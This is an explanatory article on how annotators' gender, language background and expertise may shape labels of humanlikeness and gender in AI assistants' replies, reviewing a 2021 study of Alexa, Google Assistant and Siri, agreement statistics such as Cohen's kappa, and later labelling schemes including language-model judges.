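# How annotators' gender, language and other demographics affect labels of gender and humanlikeness in AI assistants' outputs

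## What is labelled in an assistant's output, and by whom?

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language, by text or by voice. Alexa and Siri are voice assistants from Amazon and Apple. ChatGPT and Claude are chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of human writing to continue a text. Assistants' replies often seem to come from a person, and sometimes from a woman or a man in particular. This can lead people to trust a system too much and can reinforce stereotypes about women, so Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mirages* against humanlike features that serve no purpose.

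To measure how often assistants' replies suggest a human speaker, or a woman, researchers usually collect a set of replies and ask people to label each one. The resulting figures describe the assistants, but they may also reflect the people who did the labelling. For one such task, *Alexa, Google, Siri* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2021) used two annotators, both white women fluent in English and Spanish. Their labels alone can't show whether two men, or two people who learned English late in life, would have labelled the replies the same way.

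### The words, the impression and the intention

In three invented examples, a user asks an assistant for its favourite colour and it answers, "I love pink, it reminds me of my sister." Another user asks for a timer and, after a moment, hears, "Sorry, I was miles away! Your ten minutes start now." A third asks about the weather and hears, "Rain is likely in Leeds after four o'clock."

Humanlike features are properties of an output that suggest a human speaker. In the pink reply, anyone can point to the word "I", a verb of feeling and a claim to have a sister. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts the expressions found in 395 real outputs into 19 types, including expressions of emotion, of relationships and of having a body. Someone had described each of these outputs as humanlike or harmful.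 In one, Google's Gemini claimed to have experiences when it ate pizza. Some features are easier to identify than others. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tracks 14 humanlike behaviours. One of them, the use of first-person pronouns, could simply be counted, but the other 13 required a judgement on every message.

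Perceived gender is how masculine or feminine a person judges a system to be, as distinct from any gender stated in its output. The pink reply states no gender, so a reader who imagines a woman speaking has supplied the link between pink and women. Another reader may picture a man who is fond of his sister, or nobody in particular. In *Mirages*, Abercrombie and colleagues cite research in which people assigned a binary gender even to systems with no gender markers, including Q, a voice that its makers presented as genderless.

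The maker's intention may differ from both the assistant's words and the impression they give. Apple told developers not to call Siri "she" or "he", yet most of the pronouns for Siri in the forum posts that Abercrombie and colleagues analysed in 2021 were "she" or "her". A language model may also produce a phrase that nobody intended. For example, it may mention having a sister because people mention their sisters in its training text, not because anyone decided that the assistant should have one. So if the only question in the guidelines is "Is this assistant female?", annotators must guess whether to report what is stated in the text, their own impression, or what the company intended.

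Authors add to the confusion by using "anthropomorphism" in two senses. Many mean something that people do. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define it as the attribution of human-like properties to non-human entities, and use "anthropomimesis" for the human-like cues that designers put into a system. Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) use "anthropomorphism" for the humanlike behaviour that creators design into a system, and "personification" for what users project onto it. *Mirages* (2023), which shares several authors with that study, defines anthropomorphism as attribution. Ibrahim and colleagues apply "anthropomorphic" to both models' behaviour and users' perceptions. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite a review of 57 robot studies that found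 seven definitions, although the most common practice was to give none. The safest usage is "anthropomorphism" for what people attribute and "humanlike features" for what the output contains.

Axelsson and Shevlin point out that whether a robot has a nose or eyelashes should not depend on who is looking, whereas how human it seems may well depend on the viewer's experience and demographics. They present the second claim as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The distinction only partly applies to text. Whether an assistant claims to have a sister is about as clear as whether a robot has a nose, but whether its tone is warm is less clear. DeVrio and colleagues decline to draw a hard line between anthropomorphic and other expressions, partly because people differ in what strikes them as human.

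### Annotators and their backgrounds

Researchers recruit annotators to label an assistant's replies. Annotators choose each reply's label from a fixed list, following written guidelines that define the labels and usually give examples. They are asked to apply these guidelines, whereas participants in an experiment are asked for their own reactions. For example, guidelines may require a "yes" whenever the assistant claims to have a relative, however mechanical it seems to the annotator. A difference between women and men that appears among participants may therefore shrink or vanish among annotators, and guideline writers generally hope it will.

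Demographics are facts about a person's place in society, such as age, gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. Researchers can publish them in a data statement, a structured description of a language dataset that covers who produced the language and who labelled it. Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed data statements as a professional practice in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*. Annotators' backgrounds matter because, as McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) explain in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, life experience shapes what annotators know about language and about how other people use it, and so shapes how they perceive what they label.

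Language background needs more care than most of these facts, since it covers a person's first language, any other languages, proficiency in each, and dialect. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) defines a first language as the language, or one of the languages, that a person first learnt as a child. Fluency is how well the person uses a language now, and a person may not be fluent in their first language. Cheng, Burgess and colleagues (2021), in *The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics*, describe a typical case: Amy, 23, spoke only Cantonese until she started preschool in Toronto, and now considers herself fluent in English but not in Cantonese. They recommend that researchers stop using the term "native speaker" because it conflates how someone learnt a language, how well they know it and whether they identify with it.

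Annotators often label text in a language that is not their first. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports on 21 people who labelled English material, most of whom had another first language, often Italian or German. On average they had begun to learn English before the age of eight, and they rated their own reading at 5.7 out of 6. Neither an annotator's first language nor their fluency in English is enough to tell whether they would catch "miles away" as reliably as someone who grew up in Leeds.

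### Two meanings of shared gender

"Shared gender" can mean that annotators have the same gender as each other, or that a person has the same gender as the system, as when a woman listens to an assistant with a female voice.

Whether annotators share a gender with each other is independent of whether they share one with the assistant, though the two are easy to confuse. If two women label replies in a male voice, they share a gender, but neither shares the assistant's. If a man replaces one of the women, the annotators no longer share a gender, but he shares the assistant's.

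The two questions also require different studies. To learn whether women label differently from men, a researcher has to recruit both and give them the same replies. To learn whether people respond differently to a voice of their own gender, the researcher also has to vary the voice. If the study uses only a female voice, any difference between women and men might come from the match between listener and voice, or it might appear with any voice. Two female annotators cannot answer either question.

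Matching an annotator's gender to the system's also requires the system to have a gender. A female voice or a persona named Emma gives it one by design, but plain text often doesn't. If a female annotator reads the pink reply as a woman's, she and the assistant share a gender only in her perception.

### Three ways background could change a label

An annotator's background could affect the label at three points between reading a reply and answering "yes". The timer reply ("Sorry, I was miles away! Your ten minutes start now.") can illustrate all three.

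An annotator has to notice a cue before it can affect the label. In British English, "miles away" means lost in thought, so the phrase hints at a mind that wanders. Someone who doesn't know the idiom may take it for a remark about distance or skip it as filler. Annotators can miss grammatical cues in the same way. *Mirages*, by Abercrombie and colleagues, deals mainly with English but notes that other languages mark gender and animacy grammatically. For example, a Spanish-speaking assistant that describes itself as "encantada" rather than "encantado" to help has used the feminine form, a one-letter difference that a fluent reader will probably notice and a beginner may not.

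Annotators who notice the same cue may still interpret it differently. One may read "sorry" as ordinary courtesy, while another reads it as regret, which would imply a speaker that can feel regret. DeVrio and colleagues make this point about both apologies and thanks, which express emotion only if the reader takes them as sincere. Communities differ in what they treat as routine politeness, so annotators' backgrounds could plausibly affect their labels even when their English is equally good.

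Annotators must also decide how much humanlikeness is enough for a "yes". Two annotators may agree that "miles away" is a joke, that the joke hints faintly at a mind, and that the rest of the reply concerns a timer, yet label the reply differently because only one of them counts a faint hint. According to Abercrombie and colleagues in *Mirages*, anthropomorphic systems lie on a spectrum, with no particular threshold dividing them from other systems. Annotators who have to answer yes or no must still set a threshold somewhere.

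Some annotators are also consistently stricter than others. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat labelling as a kind of measurement, and separate an annotator's stable tendencies from the difficulty of the item and from passing causes such as fatigue. They found evidence of all three in labels from a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Because stable tendencies belong to individuals, one woman who labels strictly is not evidence that women in general do.

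Whichever of these processes is at work, the data show only one "yes" and one "no". Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) had the same difficulty with emotions in text in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, but learned more from datasets that recorded more than a single yes or no. In one dataset, people had rated each emotion from 0 to 3, which made it possible to separate disagreement over whether an emotion was present from disagreement over its strength. Another dataset identified its 82 raters from item to item, which showed who applied labels freely and who sparingly. Even then, the researchers describe "signatures" of disagreement rather than causes, because they could only observe patterns in existing labels. A single humanness label from each of two annotators provides much less information.

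Guidelines can narrow some of these gaps. They can set the threshold, for instance by counting any single claim to a feeling as a "yes", and they can settle many questions of interpretation, for instance by telling annotators to treat apologies as politeness. They help less with noticing, since no general rule will help an annotator spot an idiom she does not know. When guidelines are vague, annotators' backgrounds can affect the labels more. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotator, and places demographics under the annotator. It stresses that these sources interact. For example, different groups may read an ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

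Annotators' language background can affect labels in an obvious way, because some readers miss cues. The effect of their gender is less obvious in advance. It might influence what they associate with a detail such as the colour pink, or how strictly they label, or it might make no difference.

### Agreement between annotators

Inter-annotator agreement is how far annotators give the same labels to the same items. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two annotators match, but that share flatters them when one label is much more common than the other. Two people who answer "no" to nearly everything will match on nearly everything, whether or not they have read the replies. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators who sort items into categories, corrects for this:

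κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items with matching labels. Chance agreement is the share that would match if each annotator kept their own proportions of "yes" and "no" but assigned the labels at random. For a yes-or-no label, it is the product of their two "yes" proportions plus the product of their two "no" proportions. The denominator is the difference between complete agreement and chance agreement, so kappa is the annotators' agreement above chance as a fraction of that difference. A value of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

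A high kappa is evidence that two people labelled alike, but both may have labelled badly. Öhman and colleagues caution that high agreement does not necessarily mean that annotators have captured the phenomenon more faithfully, nor does low agreement necessarily mean that they have done bad work. If neither annotator knows what "miles away" means, both may answer "no" to the timer reply, and their answers will count as agreement. People with the same background are more likely to miss the same things, so their agreement cannot rule out an effect of that background.

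## What did the 2021 study of Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri ask of its two annotators?

Amazon, Google and Apple had all distanced themselves from the idea that their assistants have a gender. In a 2021 workshop paper, Abercrombie and colleagues compared those statements with the assistants' replies and with how users wrote about them. They did most of this with software, and asked annotators to label only whether a reply displayed humanness. No annotator judged whether a reply sounded like a woman's or a man's, so the annotators' own gender could have affected the humanness figures but not the study's findings about gender.

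### A hundred personal questions

The questions came from PersonaChat, a dataset of conversations in which crowdworkers played people with assigned traits and preferences. Abercrombie and colleagues drew 300 questions at random, then removed by hand those that made no sense outside their conversation and those that repeated another question in different words. They asked Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri the remaining 100 questions and recorded the 300 replies.

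The questions included "Do you have kids?", "What is your favorite color?" and "Hey whats going on?" An assistant can hardly respond to these without either answering as if it were a person or declining to. The study's percentages therefore describe how the assistants handled personal small talk, and would probably have been much lower for requests about timers and the weather.

### Gender, measured by software

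To learn how users thought of the assistants, Abercrombie and colleagues collected 39,123 reviews and forum posts and used a program to find the pronouns referring to each assistant. For Alexa, between 70% and 77% of these pronouns were "she" or "her", depending on the website. For Siri, the figure was 81%. "It" was the most common pronoun for Google Assistant, with 55% in app reviews and 80% in forum posts. The writers were anonymous, so we can't tell from these figures whether women and men chose different pronouns.

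The researchers then looked for signs of gender in the assistants' replies. Their first method used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A program calculates the numbers from a large body of text, here from Twitter, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Cosine similarity measures how close two words are on this basis, with 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The researchers took every distinct word in an assistant's replies, apart from very common words such as "the", and calculated:

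lean towards female words = average similarity to 25 female words − average similarity to 23 male words

The female list includes "she", "aunt" and "wife", and the male list "he", "uncle" and "husband". The difference was 0.0040 for Alexa, 0.0098 for Google Assistant and 0.0016 for Siri, which is tiny beside the average similarities of about 0.15. The researchers concluded that no assistant's vocabulary was skewed towards either gender, but they warned that the replies contained only a handful of words that could suggest one. Averaging over a whole vocabulary can also hide a revealing word, such as "pink" when an assistant names its favourite colour, because that word counts no more than "weather".

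The word lists also rest on assumptions. "Sexy" is on the female list, and the male list has no equivalent. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) had expanded standard lists by adding the words' nearest neighbours in an existing set of embeddings, then removing odd terms by hand. A word can therefore join the female list because people often use it in the same contexts as words for women, which may be how "sexy" got there. They caution that all measures of this kind are sensitive to the choice of words. Their main finding, from hundreds of trained models, was that bias in embeddings did not reliably predict bias in the applications that used them. They tested embeddings rather than assistants' replies, so this bears only indirectly on the 2021 results, but it is still a reason not to read much into a difference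 in the third decimal place.

The second method used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts how many of a text's words belong to categories such as pronouns or positive emotions. Abercrombie and colleagues compared each assistant's scores in 90 categories with those of film characters' lines. All three assistants were slightly closer to the female characters than to the male ones, with similarities of 0.81 against 0.79 for Alexa, 0.86 against 0.85 for Google Assistant and 0.80 against 0.77 for Siri. The researchers expected film scripts to follow gender stereotypes, so this comparison measures resemblance to how screenwriters write women, which may differ from how women talk. Pronouns were among the categories that contributed most to the difference between the female and male comparisons, but questions such as "Do you have kids?" invite answers containing "I".

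### A label made for nineteenth-century machines

For humanness, the researchers adapted a label that Coll Ardanuy, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Living Machines*, devised for sentences about machines in nineteenth-century books. In some, the machine is just an object, such as a new fire engine that a town tries out on a lake shore, while in others it seems alive, like the machine that squeaks "a pitiful warning" as its brake holds it back.

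The original scheme has two labels, animacy and humanness. A machine counts as animate if the sentence gives it the traits of a living thing, skills that only humans have, feelings or a soul. An animate machine also counts as displaying humanness if the sentence portrays it as sentient and capable of specifically human emotions. One writer complains of servants who work "like mere machines", without feeling. Those machines count as animate but not as displaying humanness, because the comparison makes the servants seem less human. Of the 593 sentences in the final dataset, 201 are labelled for animacy, and 81 of those also for humanness.

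Annotators found such sentences hard to judge. Coll Ardanuy and colleagues began with two trials on 100 sentences. The six annotators included historians, literary scholars and computational linguists. In the first trial, they filled a gap in each sentence with "human", "horse" or "machine". They chose "machine" only 62% of the time, although the missing word was always "machine" or "machines". Their agreement was 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of annotators. In the second trial, they rated how animate each machine was, and alpha was 0.43. One annotator often called a machine definitely animate when another called it definitely inanimate, especially in sentences that compared people to machines.

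Five of the annotators then discussed their disagreements and wrote guidelines together. On new sentences, alpha reached 0.74 for animacy but only 0.50 for humanness, so even experts whose group had written the guidelines found humanness harder to agree on.

Abercrombie and colleagues changed the label by applying it to assistants' own replies instead of other people's descriptions of machines, and by dropping the animacy layer. They also loosened the definition, which originally required both sentience and human emotions. In the 2021 study, a reply qualifies if it either displays sentience or claims that the assistant does something uniquely human.

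An assistant that says it loves pink displays a feeling, and one that says it remembers its school days claims a human activity, so both would meet the paper's two-part definition. "I have a sister" is less certain. Having a sister is not an activity, and many animals have one, so a strict reader could decide that the reply meets neither part, while another might think it absurd to exclude it. The definition doesn't settle such cases, but the annotation guidelines, which the researchers released with the labelled replies, may do so.

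### The annotators and their labels

Both annotators were white women, aged 29 and 31, who were fluent in English and Spanish. The study lists this fluency under first languages, although people can be fluent in a language that isn't their first. Both were PhD candidates, one in conversational AI and the other in philosophy and emotion AI.

The annotators found humanness in 47% of Google Assistant's replies, 22% of Alexa's and 12% of Siri's, or 27% overall. Much of the difference comes from how often each assistant answered. Siri failed to answer 63 of the 100 questions, Alexa 43 and Google Assistant only 8. Another 9 of Siri's replies, 13 of Alexa's and 18 of Google Assistant's were search results. If none of these replies received the humanness label, the annotators gave it to 12 of Siri's 28 remaining replies (43%), 22 of Alexa's 44 (50%) and 47 of Google Assistant's 74 (64%). Google Assistant's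 rate would then be about one and a half times Siri's, rather than about four times.

The annotators remarked that Google Assistant in particular seemed to play with the line between human and machine. In one reply it said, "I'm stuck inside a device! Help!", then added that it was joking and liked it in there. A reader could label the claim to like it there as a display of sentience, or treat the whole reply as a joke about being a machine.

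Users' pronouns did not match the annotators' labels. Google Assistant gave the most human-like replies, yet it was the only one of the three that users mostly called "it". Siri gave the fewest, and "she" made up a larger share of its pronouns than of the other two assistants'. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that the names explain this, since "Google Assistant" is not a person's name. The annotators also judged one reply at a time against a definition, while users were describing a product with a name and a voice.

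### How many replies did they disagree on?

Agreement between the two annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67 overall, which counts as "substantial" on a widely used scale. It was 0.76 for Alexa, 0.55 for Google Assistant and 0.58 for Siri.

Suppose that both annotators gave the label to the same share of replies, p. If they did so at random, one would say "yes" and the other "no" on a share of 2p(1 − p). Kappa shows how much of that chance disagreement they avoided, so what remains is:

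actual disagreement = (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p)

For Siri, p is 0.12, so the two annotators would disagree by chance on 2 × 0.12 × 0.88, or about 21 in 100 replies. Multiplying that by 1 − 0.58 gives about 9 in 100. The other figures below come from the same calculation. "Agreement on yes" is the share of one annotator's "yes" labels that the other annotator matched, and "agreement on no" is the same for "no" labels.

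| | Alexa | Google Assistant | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with the humanness label | 22% | 47% | 12% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Disagreements expected by chance, per 100 replies | 34 | 50 | 21 |
| Actual disagreements, worked back from kappa | 8 | 22 | 9 |
| Agreement on yes | 81% | 76% | 63% |
| Agreement on no | 95% | 79% | 95% |

The disagreements add up to 39, and calculating once for all 300 replies with the overall kappa and rate also gives 39.

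The annotators disagreed on nine of Siri's replies, almost the same number as for Alexa and far fewer than for Google Assistant, although Siri's kappa is close to Google Assistant's. Siri's kappa is lower than Alexa's mainly because the annotators used the label less often for Siri. Two people who seldom say "yes" would seldom disagree even by chance, so nine disagreements are a larger fraction of the number expected by chance. If they had disagreed on nine of Siri's replies but used the label as often as they did for Alexa, kappa would have been about 0.74. Abercrombie and colleagues took the lower kappas as a sign that more of Google Assistant's and Siri's output may be ambiguous, but the disagreement counts support this much less for Siri than for Google Assistant.

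Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two veterinary eye specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to judge whether each dog was fit for breeding. They disagreed on only 7 dogs, but they jointly rejected just one, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers altered the data to make joint approvals and joint rejections about equal, while keeping the 7 disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

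However, Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that a low kappa for a rare label is justified, because the real test is whether people agree on that label. When one annotator found humanness in a Siri reply, the other agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 81% for Alexa. But this rests on only a dozen or so replies, and the gap would have roughly halved if both annotators had answered "yes" on two of the replies they disagreed about.

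These calculations also assume that the published rates are close to the average of the two annotators' rates. The paper does not explain how the researchers combined two sets of labels into one percentage. If they counted a reply only when both annotators said "yes", the disagreements come to about 9 for Alexa, 22 for Google Assistant and 13 for Siri. If one "yes" was enough, the figures are about 7, 21 and 7, so Siri's replies would be noticeably more contentious than Alexa's only under the stricter rule.

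Of Siri's 100 replies, 54 were the same stock answer, which begins "Hmm... I don't have an answer for that". Kappa assumes that each item is a separate case. Kowalska and colleagues point out that the two eyes of one dog break this assumption, which makes results look more precise than they are. A sentence that appears 54 times breaks it more thoroughly, because an annotator who has judged it once has no reason to change her mind the next 53 times. Only 12% of Siri's replies have the humanness label, so the annotators must have answered "no" for this one nearly every time. Without those 54 replies, they disagreed on about 9 of the other 46, and kappa falls to about 0.5.

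### Readings that two annotators share

The same stock answer shows how agreement can hide a tendency that both annotators share. People say "hmm" while they think, so both annotators could have taken the word as a display of sentience. Siri's humanness rate would then have been 66% instead of 12%, making it the most human-like of the three assistants instead of the least, and kappa would have risen from 0.58 to about 0.80. If only one annotator had read "hmm" that way, kappa would have dropped to about zero and the problem would have been obvious.

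If both annotators were strict about everything, the rates for all three assistants would be too low, but Google Assistant would probably still come first and Siri last. However, the way they both read one phrase can reverse that order if only one assistant uses it.

Artstein and Poesio describe two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to recommend buying and a pessimist who tends to recommend selling. The analysts will often disagree, but when they give the same advice, an investor has more reason to trust it than if it came from two people who think alike. For the same reason, agreement between two women of similar age and training is weaker evidence, to the extent that their similarities affect how they read assistants' replies. Artstein and Poesio recommend using more than two annotators, which makes it less likely that all of them share an odd reading of the guidelines. A third annotator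 from the same background would help less if the odd reading came from that background.

The two annotators had similar work as well as the same gender, and their work may matter more. Abercrombie and colleagues describe them as experts. Artstein and Poesio warn that experts, especially long-term collaborators, may agree because they know what the research is for rather than because they follow the written instructions. Two doctoral researchers who think about AI and emotion may well have firmer ideas than most people about what counts as a display of sentience.

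Annotators who work together can also develop a shared interpretation. For *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) formed six pairs of researchers, who rated chatbots' replies on five-point scales and met between rounds to settle difficult cases. One scale was humanlikeness, meaning how plausibly a human could have produced the reply. This differs from the 2021 label, because a reply can sound human without claiming any feelings or activities. Two pairs repeated their rounds until their average kappa over three scales passed 0.7, but members of different pairs agreed less than partners did.

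The pairs had settled on different rules. Some judged a reply's humanlikeness on its own, while others took the conversation into account. A reply that repeated the previous message could therefore get a high score from one pair and a low score from another. The average humanlikeness score for one version of the chatbot BlenderBot 2 was 4.79 out of 5 in one group and 2.42 in another. Crowdworkers then used the guidelines that the first two pairs had written. Their agreement on humanlikeness, measured by kappa, was 0.19 among workers with one set of guidelines and 0.30 among those with the other, but only 0.09 between workers with different sets. Lee and colleagues describe the members of their pairs as diverse in gender identity and annotation experience, so partners could agree on an interpretation without sharing a background.

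The 2021 study was designed to describe assistants rather than annotators, and it had no other annotators to compare the two women with. So none of this is evidence that they shared any tendency.

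## How are humanlike features labelled now, and how much is left to the annotator?

The 2021 humanness label used a single yes-or-no question to cover both sentience and human activities. Later studies mostly take one of two other approaches. In definition-based labelling, annotators decide whether a reply contains a feature the researchers defined, such as a claim to have a family. In impression-based labelling, people say whether a reply seems humanlike to them, and the researchers leave the meaning of "humanlike" largely open.

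A definition should reduce the influence of an annotator's background, but how much depends on the feature. Annotators agree fairly well on whether a reply claims a past or a family, but they barely agree on whether it shows empathy, even when given a definition.

### Could a machine truthfully say it?

In an early scheme, *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) showed people short exchanges and asked whether a machine could truthfully give the reply, and whether they were comfortable with a machine giving it. The scheme did not use the word "humanlike". People also answered both questions about a human speaker. They answered on a scale from 1 to 5 after reading instructions that described the machine as either a humanoid robot or a chatbot from the year 2027.

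A rater can be comfortable with a chatbot making a claim that they think no chatbot could truthfully make. In one exchange, a chatbot said, "I have an older sister, she's my best friend." All four raters gave this the lowest score for whether a chatbot could truthfully say it. Three also gave it the lowest score for comfort, but the fourth gave it the highest.

The ratings came from 286 people. Those over 50 tended to rate machines' replies as less possible, while the researchers found insufficient evidence of a correlation with gender. The gender result is weak evidence that gender makes no difference, because each exchange had only about four ratings, and when people saw the same exchange twice, those who had answered 3 chose 3 again only about half the time. The researchers had also discarded more than half of the surveys for failing quality checks. The finding may not carry over to humanness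 labels, since a machine may be able to say something truthfully and still sound human.

### Fourteen behaviours, mostly with definitions to apply

Ibrahim and colleagues replaced the single question with a list. Their 14 behaviours fall into four groups:

- claims to personhood: sentience, a personal history, personal relationships, and the use of first-person pronouns
- claims to a physical existence: a body, movement, and sensory input
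- expressions of internal states: desires, emotions, and agency
- relationship-building: empathy, validation of the user's feelings or opinions, relatability, and explicit references to a friendship or romance with the user

Language models labelled all of these except the pronouns. To check the models, the researchers had 37 professional annotators label 924 dialogue turns, each made up of a user's message and an assistant's reply. Three annotators rated each turn, answering yes or no to whether a behaviour was present. They were to count only what a message directly suggested about its writer. For example, "I love going on walks with my dad" implies that the writer can walk and has a dad, but "Going on walks with your dad sounds like a great idea" implies neither.

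The instructions presented the exchange as a conversation between two people, "User A" and "User B". Gros and colleagues had instead recommended telling annotators that the speaker was a machine, because they thought annotators would probably assume it was human otherwise. Concealing the machine prevents annotators' opinions about AI from affecting their labels, but it also makes the task less like ordinary use. Annotators may read "I'm sorry to hear that" as empathy from User B but as a stock phrase from a chatbot. All 37 annotators had the same instructions, so the study can't show how much concealing the machine affected their labels.

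The table shows the annotators' agreement on each behaviour, including Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. The last column gives the share of turns on which all three annotators agreed. It is calculated from the first column, assuming that those percentages are averages over pairs of annotators. All three pairs match when the annotators agree, but only one pair matches when they split two to one, so the share is 1.5 × average agreement − 0.5.

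| Behaviour | Average agreement | Alpha | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal history | 87% | 0.62 | 81% |
| Physical movement | 84% | 0.55 | 77% |
| Personal relationships | 92% | 0.49 | 88% |
| Having a body | 85% | 0.42 | 78% |
| Sensory input | 79% | 0.35 | 69% |
| Emotions | 71% | 0.31 | 57% |
| Sentience | 69% | 0.27 | 53% |
| Validation | 70% | 0.27 | 55% |
| Agency | 72% | 0.25 | 58% |
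| Desires | 77% | 0.23 | 65% |
| Relatability | 61% | 0.20 | 42% |
| Empathy | 56% | 0.11 | 33% |
| Explicit relationship with the user | 96% | 0.10 | 93% |

The five behaviours with the highest alphas are all claims to a life or a body, which a reply usually either makes or doesn't. The last row is misleading, because alpha, like kappa, is low for rare labels, and the two figures imply that annotators used that label on only two or three turns in 100. Rarity doesn't explain the low agreement on empathy. Annotators said "yes" about half the time, and all three agreed on only a third of the turns, compared with the quarter expected from coin tosses. The definition asks whether the reply shows "understanding of and attunement to" the user's emotions or experiences, so each annotator has to decide what counts as attunement.

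The sentience label is the most relevant to the 2021 study, whose two annotators reached a kappa of 0.67 on humanness, far above the 0.27 for sentience here. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the replies differed and the 2021 label also covered human activities, but they give reason to doubt that a wider group of annotators would have agreed as closely as the two women did.

### Language models as judges

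Ibrahim and colleagues used three models from 2024, one each from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, to label 4,800 messages from each assistant. They gave each model a definition of the behaviour being labelled and some examples that lacked it, and instructed it to take messages at face value and infer nothing beyond what was explicit. Each model judged every message three times, and the researchers counted a behaviour as present if at least two of the three models usually labelled it so. They did not use sociodemographic prompting, which means asking a model to answer as, for example, a woman or an older person might.

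To check the models, the researchers picked one of the three annotators at random for each turn and compared that person's answers with the models'. The benchmark was the agreement between the other two annotators. The models generally met it, although GPT-4 Turbo fell short on validation. For empathy, however, the annotators hardly agreed with each other, so the benchmark was very low. The same caution applies to *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), in which a model judge matched 87% of the human labels for whether a reply complied with a request, but two annotators agreed on those labels with a kappa of only 0.45.

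A second check compared the models' combined labels with the majority view of the annotators. It used precision, the share of a judge's labels that match the human majority, averaged over "yes" and "no" labels according to how common they are. Precision was 0.96 for personal relationships, 0.81 for sentience and 0.64 for empathy. On sentience, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.52 and the other two models about 0.8, so the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of annotator. Labelling with models still depends on people, because the standard for a correct label is the majority vote of three people.

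Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) reused these definitions on a much larger scale in *Not What, But How*. They had a small Llama model look for nine of the behaviours in about 1.1 million replies to questions from Reddit. Two annotators then saw the model's labels for 150 replies and marked each label correct or incorrect. Their agreement with each other was between 0.98 and 1.00 on all nine behaviours, including 0.99 for empathy.

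This near-perfect agreement on empathy is weak evidence of how the two annotators would have labelled the replies themselves. Someone shown the label "no empathy" may accept it, even if they would have been unsure which label to choose on their own. The measure also rises when both annotators accept nearly every label. One accepted 94% of the model's empathy labels and the other 95%, so they would have scored about 0.94 even if they had picked at random which labels to reject.

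Pawar and colleagues left out claims to a body, movement and sensory input, arguing that text alone can't reliably verify them and that including them would make the labels noisier. Yet annotators in the earlier study agreed much more on these claims than on empathy, which Pawar and colleagues kept. Annotators can recognise a chatbot's claim that it went for a walk without verifying it.

### Asking what seems humanlike

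Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, put the words "to you" in their questions to encourage people to give their own impressions. Their 350 participants each read four exchanges between a user and an AI system. Participants highlighted whatever seemed humanlike to them, rated the whole text on a five-point scale and chose reasons from a list. They then rewrote the text to make it less humanlike.

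Two participants assessed each of the 700 texts, and at least one of them found humanlike behaviour in about 80%. This doesn't show how often they agreed, because the figure would be the same if both flagged the same 80% of texts or if each flagged a different 40%. Some of their reasons would probably not appear in a researcher's list of definitions. For example, participants took long answers as a sign of thought, and factual or grammatical errors as a sign of human fallibility.

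However, the instructions may have influenced participants' impressions. They began with a warning that AI-generated texts that seem too humanlike "can be problematic". One of the worked examples presented "I'm just an AI, I don't have personal opinions or beliefs" as humanlike because the word "I" might suggest a sense of self. Some participants who later highlighted "I" may have been following that example.

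At the end, participants rated how much they agreed that they preferred more humanlike text, and their answers ranged across all five options, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. One person found such text "more friendly and relatable", and another "creepy and less helpful". If people who find it creepy are also quicker to notice it, their attitudes will affect their labels. A difference between women's and men's labels could then come from how they feel about AI, even if both read the words the same way.

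Labels based on impressions can also produce relatively high agreement. In *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025), four students judged whether texts came from a humanlike source and, separately, whether the source was feminine or masculine. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was above 0.6 for humanlike tone and above 0.4 for gender. Both figures are higher than most of the alphas for defined behaviours. But the students already knew the project, and the researchers had chosen texts from across the range of an automatic score, which probably supplied many clear cases.

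The students' labels served to validate that score, which uses the language model GPT-2:

humanlike tone = log [probability of the text after "He said" or "She said" / probability of the text after "It said"]

A positive score means that the text is more likely to come from a person, according to GPT-2's probabilities. The gender score compares "She said" with "He said" in the same way. Among language model outputs, texts that scored as more humanlike also tended to score as more feminine. Annotators don't have to label each new text, but the evidence that the scores match what people perceive comes from four students' impressions.

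### Two researchers and a generous reading

For *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026), two researchers read 2,000 ChatGPT replies, along with replies to 100 prompts written to draw out humanlike behaviour, and developed 17 categories with no fixed list to start from. The paper calls this a "generous interpretation" of humanlike responses. For instance, they filed "I see", at the start of a reply about a blocked website, under embodiment because seeing requires eyes, though most fluent speakers would take it to mean "I understand".

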